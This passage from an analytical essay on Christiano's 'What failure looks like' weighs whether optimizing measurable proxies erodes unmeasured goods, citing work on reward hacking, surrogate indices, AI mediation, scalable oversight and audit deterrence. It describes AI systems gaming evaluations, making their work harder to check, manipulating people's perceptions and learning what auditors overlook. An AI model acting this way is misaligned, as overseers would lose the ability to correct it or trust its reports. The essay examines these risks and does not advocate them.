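An AI system with some concern for unmeasured goods could keep c above zero. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to such systems. The system's behavior follows its evaluation to a degree λ, between 0 and 1, and follows what its designers want to a degree 1 − λ. They prove that a system with limited resources will tend to put too little effort into qualities that the evaluation omits, whatever training method its developers use, and they call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

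The loss can still be small. In the three-good example, suppose λ is one half and the evaluation weights a and b correctly. The system then chooses roughly 5.33, 5.33, 1.33. True value is 5.77 out of a possible 6.0 if it is the sum of the square roots, but only about 38 out of 64 if it is the product. The loss is smaller if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

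They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools. Every pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero. That result follows from their assumptions, but their further claim that distortion keeps growing does not. In their own model, a system with no evaluation at all would give every quality the same reduced weight, so it would divide its effort exactly as its designers wished. As with the builder, the distortion comes from rewarding some things and not others. The share of qualities covered is also a poor guide to whether the missing ones are important.

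### When updating the proxy works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's most encouraging results concern a person who can change the proxy. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. If the robot is unrestricted, turning it off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as doing so benefits the included ones.

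The person's best strategy is then to name the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates, every step is guaranteed to make the person better off until the most valuable omitted attribute is worth as much at the margin as the named ones.

In the three-good example, suppose the society starts with a, b and c at 1, 1 and 10, so that true value, the sum of their square roots, is 5.16. The person can name two goods and sensibly chooses a and b, which are scarce. The robot moves resources out of c, and value rises to 6.0 at 4, 4, 4. If it continues with the same proxy, it ends at 6, 6, 0, where value is 4.90, lower than at the start. Pursuing the proxy raised value until the three goods were equal, but only someone who could see c would have known to stop there.

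*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a related theorem about optimizing a language model's output. Under fairly general conditions, pushing harder on a proxy either helps throughout, hurts throughout, or switches between helping and hurting exactly once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person sees the whole state of the world, even though the robot's proxy is incomplete. This is a difficulty for the optimist, since in the argument for drift, goods are missing from the proxy largely because people don't know what is happening to those goods. The theorem also requires that people react quickly compared with the pace of change and that the robot doesn't interfere with the updates. Christiano's fourth premise, that repair will become too hard for human reasoning, amounts to predicting that these conditions will stop holding.

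If the robot could also hold every omitted attribute constant, repeated updates would lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this would be hard to achieve. The robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has told it about.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens if designers must get the objective right in advance. They grant that designers can typically patch a failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The main theorem makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although they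 extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes. Because the theorem applies to a fixed objective, it is more a reason to keep correcting the objective than evidence that correction will fail.

Marklund and colleagues' remedy is to limit optimization, which resembles the builder's fixed fee. Their Goldilocks' Law states that, even with very little information about people's wishes, some proxy combined with limited optimization does better than no optimization. Developers already limit optimization by keeping a model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable combination exists but don't show how to find it, and they note that limiting optimization also gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

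### What the models leave out

In the three-good example, nothing happens when c reaches zero. Real people may complain, move away or vote for someone else, and the correction loop could then add c just as it added b. Starting from 6, 6, 0, returning one unit to c raises true value from 4.90 to 5.69 under the square roots.

The example also assumes that the optimizer cannot influence the measure, so every recorded unit of a is real. Police commanders who rewrite reports break that assumption. Wang and Huang conjecture, but say they haven't proved, that beyond some level of capability an AI system will gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better, and that a more capable system could then leave its designers worse off. The example also leaves out competition between firms, though *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) adds markets to a similar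 model, in which an AI agent divides fixed capacity between useful work and a proxy score.

Finally, each model assumes a single true value, but people in real societies disagree about what is valuable. Suppose half the residents of a city value its goods by the square roots and the other half by the product. When the goods are at 24, 24 and 0, the first half are better off than they have ever been, while for the second half the value of the goods has fallen to zero.

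## The reply that AI will improve measurement

Christiano's argument depends on the world becoming too complicated for human reasoning to repair. Rohin Shah, commenting on *What failure looks like*, thought Part I assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, although people could plausibly use more capable AI to improve it. For that reason, he somewhat expected even Part I to be solved by default. Shah noted that Christiano had been promoting using AI this way, but that it also seemed a natural thing for anyone with powerful AI to do.

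The same search that finds new ways to lower recorded crime can also look for ways the records mislead. City officials who can't follow their own recording system could have an AI explain it, test it and list the points where a police force could cheat. John Maxwell, another commenter, suggested applying trial and error to measurement itself. He asked why developers couldn't try many measurements and see which generalizes best.

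### Easier to check, cheaper to measure

These suggestions help only if people can tell a good measurement from a bad one. Optimists point out that checking an answer often takes much less skill than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Designing a crime-recording system is hard, but checking whether a particular complaint was recorded as a crime is easy. This advantage shrinks when the claim is that something has no flaws, because even a thousand good cases don't rule out a bad one.

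The cost of measurement matters as much as skill. Detecting a very small change in how safe people feel walking home took about 40,000 people in each of two groups. At $50 an interview, that survey would cost $4 million, which few cities would pay to evaluate one patrol policy. At 50 cents, it would cost $40,000. A good is worth measuring when the expected benefit of knowing about it exceeds the cost, so more goods become worth measuring as the cost falls.

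Cheap labor alone isn't enough to measure a result that hasn't happened yet, or to settle an argument about what counts as success. Each of the four properties that make goods hard to measure requires its own method.

### Predicting delayed results

The best-developed method for delay is the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, apply to job training. It predicts a long-term effect from several short-term ones. Suppose researchers want to know how a school program will affect adult earnings. They have an experiment that assigned students to the program at random and recorded their test scores soon afterward. They also have older records of other students' scores and eventual earnings, with no information about the program. Write S for the short-term outcomes, X for background characteristics and Y for the long-term outcome. The index is the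 average long-term outcome in the older records among people with a given S and X:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

The researchers calculate μ for everyone in the experiment. Their estimate of the long-term effect is

average μ in the program − average μ outside it.

This requires two assumptions besides random assignment. Surrogacy means that once researchers know a person's S and X, knowing whether that person was in the program doesn't help them predict Y. It fails if the program also improves earnings through, say, social skills that the tests don't measure. Comparability means that S and X predict Y equally well in the experiment and in the older records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as assumptions that the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes doesn't change.

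Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a program that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside, begun in the late 1980s, 4,405 people were eligible for the program and 1,040 were not. Over nine years, the program raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-term Riverside results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They then compared its predictions with those of a naive method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

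| Quarters of Riverside data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The naive method does badly because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. With a year and a half of data, the index comes within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. For quarterly earnings it gives $239, compared with a true figure of $249 and a naive estimate of $327.

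This is an impressive result, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed a direct test and comparability failed one. If the researchers drop surrogacy and keep comparability, the data allow any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, so they can't say whether the program helped. They also knew that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data. Someone who stopped after two quarters would have found about half the true effect and couldn't have noticed the error, because the assumptions can't be tested until long-term results arrive. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against long experiments.

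*Estimating long-term treatment effects* begins such checks with nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the short-term data missed some of the ways the programs worked. Its standard errors were about half as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes. Such an estimate can serve as a rough lower bound, which is far better than no estimate. But a government that relied on these estimates would slightly undervalue slow benefits each time, which is the bias it wanted to remove.

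### When people optimize the prediction

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) proves that if the assumptions hold for every option considered, the policy that scores best on the index is also best in the long run. Optimizing the index does harm because it favors options for which the assumptions fail.

Suppose that in the old school records each extra point on a test goes with $200 more in annual earnings, because more skilled students score higher and earn more. Good teaching raises scores by 10 points and earnings by $2,000. Drilling students on past papers raises scores by 15 points, but only 3 of those reflect skill, so earnings rise by $600. The index predicts earnings gains of $2,000 from teaching and $3,000 from drilling, so the school chooses drilling. Surrogacy has failed, since a drilled student now earns less than a taught student with the same score. Using several tests makes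 it harder to raise scores without a matching gain in skill, as Athey and colleagues note, though a school with enough options may find a way to do so on all of them.

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, and their record is somewhat encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision to launch a feature would have been the same after two weeks as after two months 95 percent of the time. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds that the precision of the launch decisions was 79 percent, so about one in five of the launches that looked right after two weeks no longer did after nine weeks. Two months is also a short time for judging effects on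 education or public trust.

The exceptions are more worrying than their number suggests, because they cluster in areas such as content quality. Facebook once weakened its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A company that ran the experiment for only a month would have concluded that clickbait was good for business. Even the two-year result only shows how much people used Facebook, which is a proxy for whether they were better off.

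In one participant's example of metric gaming, a platform finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts much about activity on day 60. Short-term and long-term results can also diverge without gaming. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes a change to a streaming service that greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduces it among those about to leave. Total viewing rises while the number of subscribers falls.

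More capable AI could build indices from far richer data, including what people write and say. However, workshop participants distrusted indices they couldn't explain, because managers need to know why a prediction changed. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment.

### Interviewing everyone

When a loss is spread thinly over many people, AI can help measure it by collecting accounts from more of them. Ordinary polls have room for only a few questions, and the answers can depend on the wording. An AI interviewer could ask 80,000 residents about their walk home, follow up on vague answers and sort the replies by cause. Text analysis could also sort complaints and local forum posts that no official has time to read. Sensors could count how many people walk through a park after dark, which may be better evidence of how safe people feel than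 what they say.

A larger sample reduces random error but not an error that affects a whole group. With 40,000 people in each group, random error in the comparison is about 0.007 standard deviations, small enough to detect a change of 0.02. But suppose the software misreads one district's way of speaking, so that its residents seem 0.02 standard deviations more at ease than they are. That mistake would cancel out the effect of losing the patrols, and interviewing a million more people wouldn't reveal it. The concern is realistic, since *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English.

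Optimists can reasonably answer that people can read a random sample of the interviews and measure how far the software's scores differ from their own. If the software is fairly accurate, those differences vary much less than the residents' feelings do, so the sample can be small. If the standard deviation of the differences is a tenth as large, the earlier rule of thumb gives 400 interviews per group instead of 40,000. A few trained readers could manage that, but they would not catch errors they share with the software or hear from residents who refuse to talk to it. Sensors have a further problem, because a park full of cameras may leave people less at ease.

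### Experiments on what would have happened

The standard way to find out what a policy prevents is a randomized experiment. Software has made these experiments easy to run. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Each experiment randomly assigns users to the old version or a new one and compares the results. If AI made public administration similarly easy to vary and monitor, a city could randomize patrols, street lighting and youth programs across neighborhoods and learn how many burglaries each one prevents.

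The platforms' experience also shows a limit, because their typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Long experiments remain burdensome, partly because engineers must maintain two versions of a product and partly because some users must go without an improvement. Companies also tend to reserve them for their most important changes, so the results may not apply to ordinary ones. Short, easy experiments therefore help most with goals that people can measure quickly, as Christiano's second premise predicts.

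Simulation might avoid the wait for long-term outcomes. A language model can simulate how thousands of residents would respond to a new policy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains why this is harder for long-term outcomes. The simulated response has to stand in for the short-term human response, which in turn has to stand in for the long-term outcome. The conclusion therefore depends on two sets of surrogacy assumptions, which together are stricter and harder to justify than the usual set. For an event that nobody can repeat, such as the federal takeover of policing in Washington, a simulation can estimate what would have happened otherwise, but no experiment could check the estimate.

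### Agreeing on what counts

People who disagree about what counts as success need a way to settle the disagreement, or at least to reach a compromise. They can do this without AI. In the early 2000s, critics argued that the American system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to some patients. Patients, doctors and advocates developed a new formula through repeated public consultations. It weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups praised the change. The only serious limitation Tessler and colleagues describe is that the process took 20 years.

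AI mediation is meant to make such a process faster. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticize the chosen statement, the system revises it, and they say which version they prefer. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

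The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. The first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. Repeating the experiment with a demographically representative British sample produced similar results.

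These groups had at most five members, while a city can have a million residents. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements, first in groups of ten and then all together. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. This was still a proposal when Tessler and colleagues wrote, and there had been relatively little empirical work on how well AI tools for deliberation perform.

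The system also optimizes a proxy. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, its designers built it "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". Tessler and colleagues warn that maximizing approval in large groups could produce short, bland statements that everyone can accept because they have little content. Someone must also choose the voting rule. An earlier version compared rules that weighed all participants equally with one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. Residents who disagree about how to weigh police searches against burglaries may well disagree about that choice too. Even so, a mediator can show them which parts of their dispute are real and which come from misunderstanding, and that could be enough for them to agree on a set of measures.

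### Judging work that nobody could do alone

All these methods leave people relying on AI whose work they may not be able to judge. It is already hard to tell whether a statement meant to combine 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem by using AI to help people check AI, mainly through critique, debate and decomposition.

With critique, one model produces an answer and another lists its possible flaws. The overseer then judges whether each alleged flaw is real, without having to search the whole answer. For example, a critic might report that the group statement mentions support for a curfew when no resident proposed one, and the overseer can search the residents' opinions for the word "curfew". The method fails if the critic misses a flaw, or if the overseer can't tell a sound criticism from a plausible but false one.

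Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose such mistakes. Two AI systems defend different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose one defends its answer with a chain of 1,000 steps. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single step. The person may be able to judge that step without understanding the rest. This works if lies are harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent. It offers little protection if both debaters miss the same mistake, or if the judge can't evaluate the disputed step, as was the case for Wentworth's medieval lord.

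Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for a person to check. Researchers used it to summarize entire books with a model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time. The model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A person can check each step by reading a page or two. But checking the parts separately misses some errors. A novel's narrator might be lying throughout without any single passage revealing it. Similarly, a thousand policies can each be reasonable but cause harm together.

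### Better measures become targets too

Each new tool gives people and machines another number to optimize. Schools can choose programs that raise the index, AI mediators can learn to write whatever people approve of, and debaters can learn what persuades a judge. The tools also help the optimizer directly, because a company that can interview 80,000 people for $40,000 can use the answers to learn which manipulations people don't notice. Christiano already accepts that measurement can improve, but only until people leave the repairs to trial and error.

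An optimist can answer that no measure has to survive unlimited optimization. Society can use cheap measures for everyday decisions and keep a few expensive, accurate ones to check them. Suppose a police force gains g by manipulating its figures, a thorough audit would catch it with probability p, and the penalty is F. Manipulation doesn't pay if

p × F > g.

An audit that reaches one case in a hundred is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is more than a hundred times the gain. A city therefore doesn't have to measure everything well, as long as nobody knows what it will check. Long-term experiments can provide a similar check on surrogate indices by showing which ones have stopped working, so researchers can replace those.

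This is a strong answer for manipulation that a thorough audit would find. It is weaker for harms that even the best audit misses, since no penalty helps when the chance of detection, p, is zero. If developers also train AI systems on the audit results, the systems may learn what auditors overlook, as Wentworth's programmers did when they made their software fail silently. The more accurate audit then becomes a target too. For the optimist's answer to hold, developers would have to keep some checks out of training and use them only to decide whether to trust a system.

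People's ability to keep producing such checks depends partly on how well-behaved the AI helping them is. Carl Shulman expected people with fairly aligned AI to use it immediately to make better-aligned AI, and to largely reverse things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that such systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. He thought the plan would most plausibly work if they produced solutions that people could check, but in that case supervising AI would have been relatively easy anyway. He granted that each generation of somewhat aligned systems might help people build and check a slightly better one, but called this a big assumption because people and AI together would have to keep improving at every step.

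## The reply that neglected goods show up in the end

Optimists have a second reply, which could hold even if official measures never improved. A good that matters affects people's lives, and people respond to those effects whether or not anyone measures them. Suppose the city ends its evening foot patrols and residents feel less safe, but neither the crime records nor the victim survey changes. Some residents will stop going out after dark, restaurants will lose customers, and a few families will move away. The restaurant owners will then complain to the council. This reply also partly answers Wentworth's worry that people don't know which questions to ask, because nobody had to think of measuring unease beforehand.

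### Leaving and complaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two basic ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. A customer who switches bakeries costs the baker money without having to explain herself or even know exactly what she disliked. But her departure gives the baker little idea of what to fix. A complaint is more informative but takes more time.

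Exit can also weaken voice. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. The customers who might have fought hardest for improvement switched to trucks, and the railway's managers had little reason to mind because the government covered its losses. Similarly, the residents who care most about the patrols and can afford to move may be the first to leave the city. Complaints then fall, and a police chief judged by complaints appears to be doing better.

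### House prices and wages

When people avoid a place, house prices there tend to fall. Economists use hedonic pricing to work out what buyers are avoiding. They treat a house as a bundle of features, such as bedrooms, schools and clean air, and estimate how much each one adds to the price. If P is the price and q is air quality, then ∂P/∂q is the extra amount buyers pay for slightly cleaner air when nothing else about the house differs.

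In practice, other things do differ. Busy cities often have both dirty air and good jobs, so a simple comparison can make pollution look harmless or even attractive. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, avoided this problem by using the American Clean Air Act, which imposed strict rules on polluters in counties where particulates exceeded a federal ceiling. Pollution fell substantially in those counties, and house prices rose. Dividing the effect of regulation on prices by its effect on pollution gives a value for cleaner air. For example, if regulation cut particulates by 10 units and raised prices by 10 percent, each unit would be worth about 1 percent of a house's price. This assumes that regulation affected prices only by cleaning the air, not by, say, closing factories.

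In an earlier version of the study, Chay and Greenstone (1998) estimated that a one-unit reduction in suspended particulates raised home values by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. A summary of their work put the national gains from pollution regulation in the 1970s at possibly more than $80 billion. Most buyers had presumably never looked up a particulate reading, so this is good evidence for the optimist.

Wages can work the same way. Suppose two similar jobs pay $40,000 and $41,000 a year, and the better-paid one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. For every 10,000 workers who take the more dangerous job, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and one more worker is expected to die. An employer who makes a job more dangerous should therefore have to pay more, provided that workers know about the danger and can find work elsewhere.

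But house prices seem to leave out much of the harm from air pollution. In *The True Cost of Air Pollution*, Sullivan (2016) wrote that older estimates from house prices valued a unit of cleaner air at $233 to $260, a fraction of what pollution costs in deaths, and that better methods hadn't closed the gap. He listed Chay and Greenstone's figure as $191. Sullivan called the low estimates a puzzle because house prices do respond to school funding, crime and even the risk of childhood cancer. Buyers may not know how much the air harms them, or researchers may be misjudging how much pollution reaches each house.

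Hedonic pricing has another limitation, more important for drift, because it works by comparing places. If the air got equally worse everywhere, buyers would have no cleaner county to pay extra for. Chay and Greenstone also relied on government measurements of particulates. Without them, they would have seen prices rise in some counties without knowing that air quality was involved.

### Courts, newspapers, elections and science

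Other channels are better at finding causes. A class action combines thousands of losses that are too small to sue over individually, and a court can force a company to hand over its internal records. Reporters and scientists build careers on finding harms that others missed. Voters can remove a government because life has got worse, even if they don't know why, though they may punish it for something it didn't cause, such as a drought.

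Some of the best evidence for these channels comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report starvation, and governments that ignore it risk losing the next election. India suffered terrible famines under British rule and has avoided famine on that scale since independence. But Sen pointed out that India's press and elections did much less about everyday undernourishment, which harmed children year after year without becoming a crisis.

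### Three objections to Part I

In December 2019, a writer using the name Grue_Slinky posted *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which makes three objections to Part I of Christiano's essay. The first is that people have handled powerful new methods well in the past. In the 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. One early use was to find the cheapest nutritious diet, and it worked well. The result showed that the economist George Stigler's earlier estimate had been off by only 24 cents a year, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025).

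In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, so he used a computer to find a diet under 1,500 calories that would leave him feeling full. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

Grue_Slinky argued that people usually try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it fails, and stop using it there. People seem to value love, honor and justice as much as ever, though someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget about them. One commenter replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, while the systems in Part I act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another thought history offered little precedent because Part I applies only once AI is responsible for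 more than about 90 percent of the economy. The point about recommendations seems stronger, because Dantzig could see that the diet was absurd by reading it, and would soon have noticed if he had tried to eat it.

The second objection was that companies already used a lot of machine learning by 2019, yet Grue_Slinky saw no sign of the drift that Part I predicts. Commenters replied that AI still had a very minor economic impact, and that concerns about biased classifiers might be an early sign, since nobody could measure fairness. One cited the AI researcher Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms were changing users to make them more predictable. With so little of the economy automated, the absence of obvious drift was weak evidence either way.

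Grue_Slinky's last objection was that Part I gives no reason to single out measurability. Machine learning also struggled with small datasets and with cause and effect, and someone could tell a disaster story about either. A commenter answered that AI would probably overcome those other weaknesses. The commenter thought the ability most likely to be missing was doing what people mean rather than what they measure, but expected AI to gain that ability too.

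In a reply to *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a commenter who appears to be Christiano adds that organizations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete the rest. If AI makes such goals even easier to pursue, these organizations will gain influence. It is harder to see how a shortage of macroeconomic data would have that effect.

### Four links

For any of these channels to work, a loss has to produce a signal, someone has to attribute the signal correctly, that person needs the power to act, and the action has to come in time. Let p₁ to p₄ be the probabilities of these four links, each given that the earlier ones held. Then

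P(repair) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If each of the four links holds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain holds only 41 percent of the time. The optimist can fairly answer that society has many chains. If five independent chains each have a 41 percent chance of holding, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one does. But the chains may not be independent. If all five need someone to discover the same cause, and the chance of that is 30 percent, the chance of repair cannot exceed 30 percent, however many newspapers and courts there are.

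The signal can fail because people get used to what they have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen noticed a related problem in Indian health surveys. People in Kerala, which had the highest life expectancy in the country, reported much more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were shorter. Someone who has had little schooling and rarely sees a doctor may think of a treatable condition as normal. A government that relied on these reports would have sent its doctors to Kerala. Death records provided an independent check, but many goods have no such check.

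A loss can also go unnoticed because the people who remember the earlier state retire or die. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this as shifting baselines. Each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. If a good declines by 1 percent a year, about a quarter of it disappears over a 30-year career. After three such careers in a row, about 60 percent is gone, but each person has seen a decline of only about a quarter. Old records can correct this if somebody kept them, and AI should make them much easier to search.

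Adaptation and forgetting happen without anyone intending them. The AI systems in Part I of *What failure looks like* also manipulate people's perceptions, and the essay lists appearing prosperous among the easily measured goals. Such manipulation would distort several channels at once. For example, home buyers pay for the safety they believe a district has, so a false sense of security would keep prices high.

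It would also be hard to write a rule against such influence. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson observed that no sharp line separates a law-enforcement AI's education programs from rewiring people's brains. Still, a man whose television is gone knows he has been burgled, whatever the police tell him. Manipulation is a more serious threat for goods that, unlike bread, people can't judge for themselves.

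Even a clear signal may not lead to a correction. If restaurants near the old patrol route close, the cause could be fear, higher rents or food delivery, and the owners may blame the wrong one. The people who lose most may also have the least power. House prices mainly reflect the wishes of people who can afford houses, and neither children nor future residents can vote.

### Whether the response comes in time

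The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect enough time for neglected goods to show up. Their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", compares AI to electricity and objects to treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology*, 2025). They divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and many law firms adopting the tool (diffusion). Diffusion is slow because companies have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative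 effects to unfold over decades.

They also recommend resilience, which means spreading defenses across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint, such as control over who can have the technology. For the four links, that means adding channels that don't all fail together. The original essay emphasized resilience against catastrophes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that they should have been clearer about its role in more diffuse risks, and that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. That is sensible advice for protecting goods that nobody measures.

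The argument about speed applies less clearly to drift. Narayanan and Kapoor used it mainly to explain why AI would change the labor market slowly, but a chatbot that flatters its users can reach millions of people without any company reorganizing its work. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, says they make good points about slow adoption, especially where safety is critical, but argues that they understate how much AI could change what it means to be human.

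A drift that takes fifty years leaves more time to respond than one that takes two, but many of the people who would have objected will have died by the end.

### Losses that nobody notices

If every channel fails and nobody ever notices the loss, it isn't obvious that anything bad has happened. On one view, a life goes well or badly only according to how it feels to the person living it, so whatever a society lost by drifting wasn't worth worrying about if its people are as happy as they would have been otherwise. But even on this view an unnoticed loss can be bad, because people can be less happy than they would have been without knowing it. A girl who grows up where no children play outside may never miss it, but she may still be less happy than she would have been if they did.

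Others think people can lose something important without feeling any worse. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He argued that they would have reason not to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they have done them. Similarly, Christiano's deceived investors have lost something they wanted, even if they die content.

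A commenter on Grue_Slinky's essay pictured Part I as a world where everyone alive leads a great life, including love, honor and justice, but has little control over the future. The commenter thought such a world would have lost more than 99 percent of its potential value if future lives count as much as present ones. The commenter had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found Part I convincing as a world where daily life is worse than it is now, which would give people reasons to complain, move away or vote for someone else. But in the commenter's version, restaurants stay full and house prices hold up, so none of the usual signals would reveal the loss.

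## States and armies that managed by numbers

Foresters, generals and hospital managers have all found faults in their measures, fixed them and carried on, in some cases for generations. Their records can be used to test whether such fixes are enough to keep an organization working toward its goals. The test is fairly easy, because the people being judged were about as capable as the people checking them. Christiano's argument concerns what happens when those being judged become more capable than those checking them.

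### Counting timber

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from their forests. James Scott's 1998 book *Seeing Like a State* opens with the method their foresters developed. They sorted trees into size classes, worked out the usable wood in a standard tree of each class, and counted the trees. If class i has nᵢ trees, each with vᵢ cubic meters of wood, the forest holds

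V = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …

A forest with 1,000 trees of 0.5 cubic meters each and 400 of 1.2 cubic meters each contains 980 cubic meters of timber. That total leaves out the firewood, fodder and medicinal plants that villagers gathered, and nearly everything else that lived in the forest.

Foresters then made the forest match the calculation by planting Norway spruce or Scotch pine in rows of a single age and clearing the underbrush. Scott calls this legibility, which means making something simple enough for central officials to count and administer. Officials could predict a legible forest's revenue without visiting it.

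In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, the economist DeLong (1999) writes that forest owners prospered for the first century or so. For the later decline, Scott relied on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that timber production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Clearing the ground had removed the dead wood and animals that replenished the soil. Foresters tried to restore what was missing by hanging nesting boxes in place of hollow trees, reintroducing spiders, and raising ant colonies for schoolchildren to tend.

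Specialists in plantation forestry are less sure that there was a general decline. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans attributes much of the trouble in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that relies on much of the same research, reports that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. It adds that European forests were generally growing faster than 50 years earlier, partly because of extra carbon dioxide in the air and nitrogen in the rain. Older studies may also exaggerate the decline, because researchers mostly went where someone had reported a problem.

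Pine in South Australia is a better documented case. By the 1960s, the second crop was growing about 30 percent less than the first. Researchers found that clearing the land between crops removed organic matter, and that weeds were moving in. Growers changed how they cleared the land and managed weeds, and they planted better stock. FAO reports that second and third crops now outgrow the first. Chinese fir has fared worse, with Evans citing losses of around 10 percent in the second crop and up to a further 40 percent in the third, which could leave little more than half the original yield.

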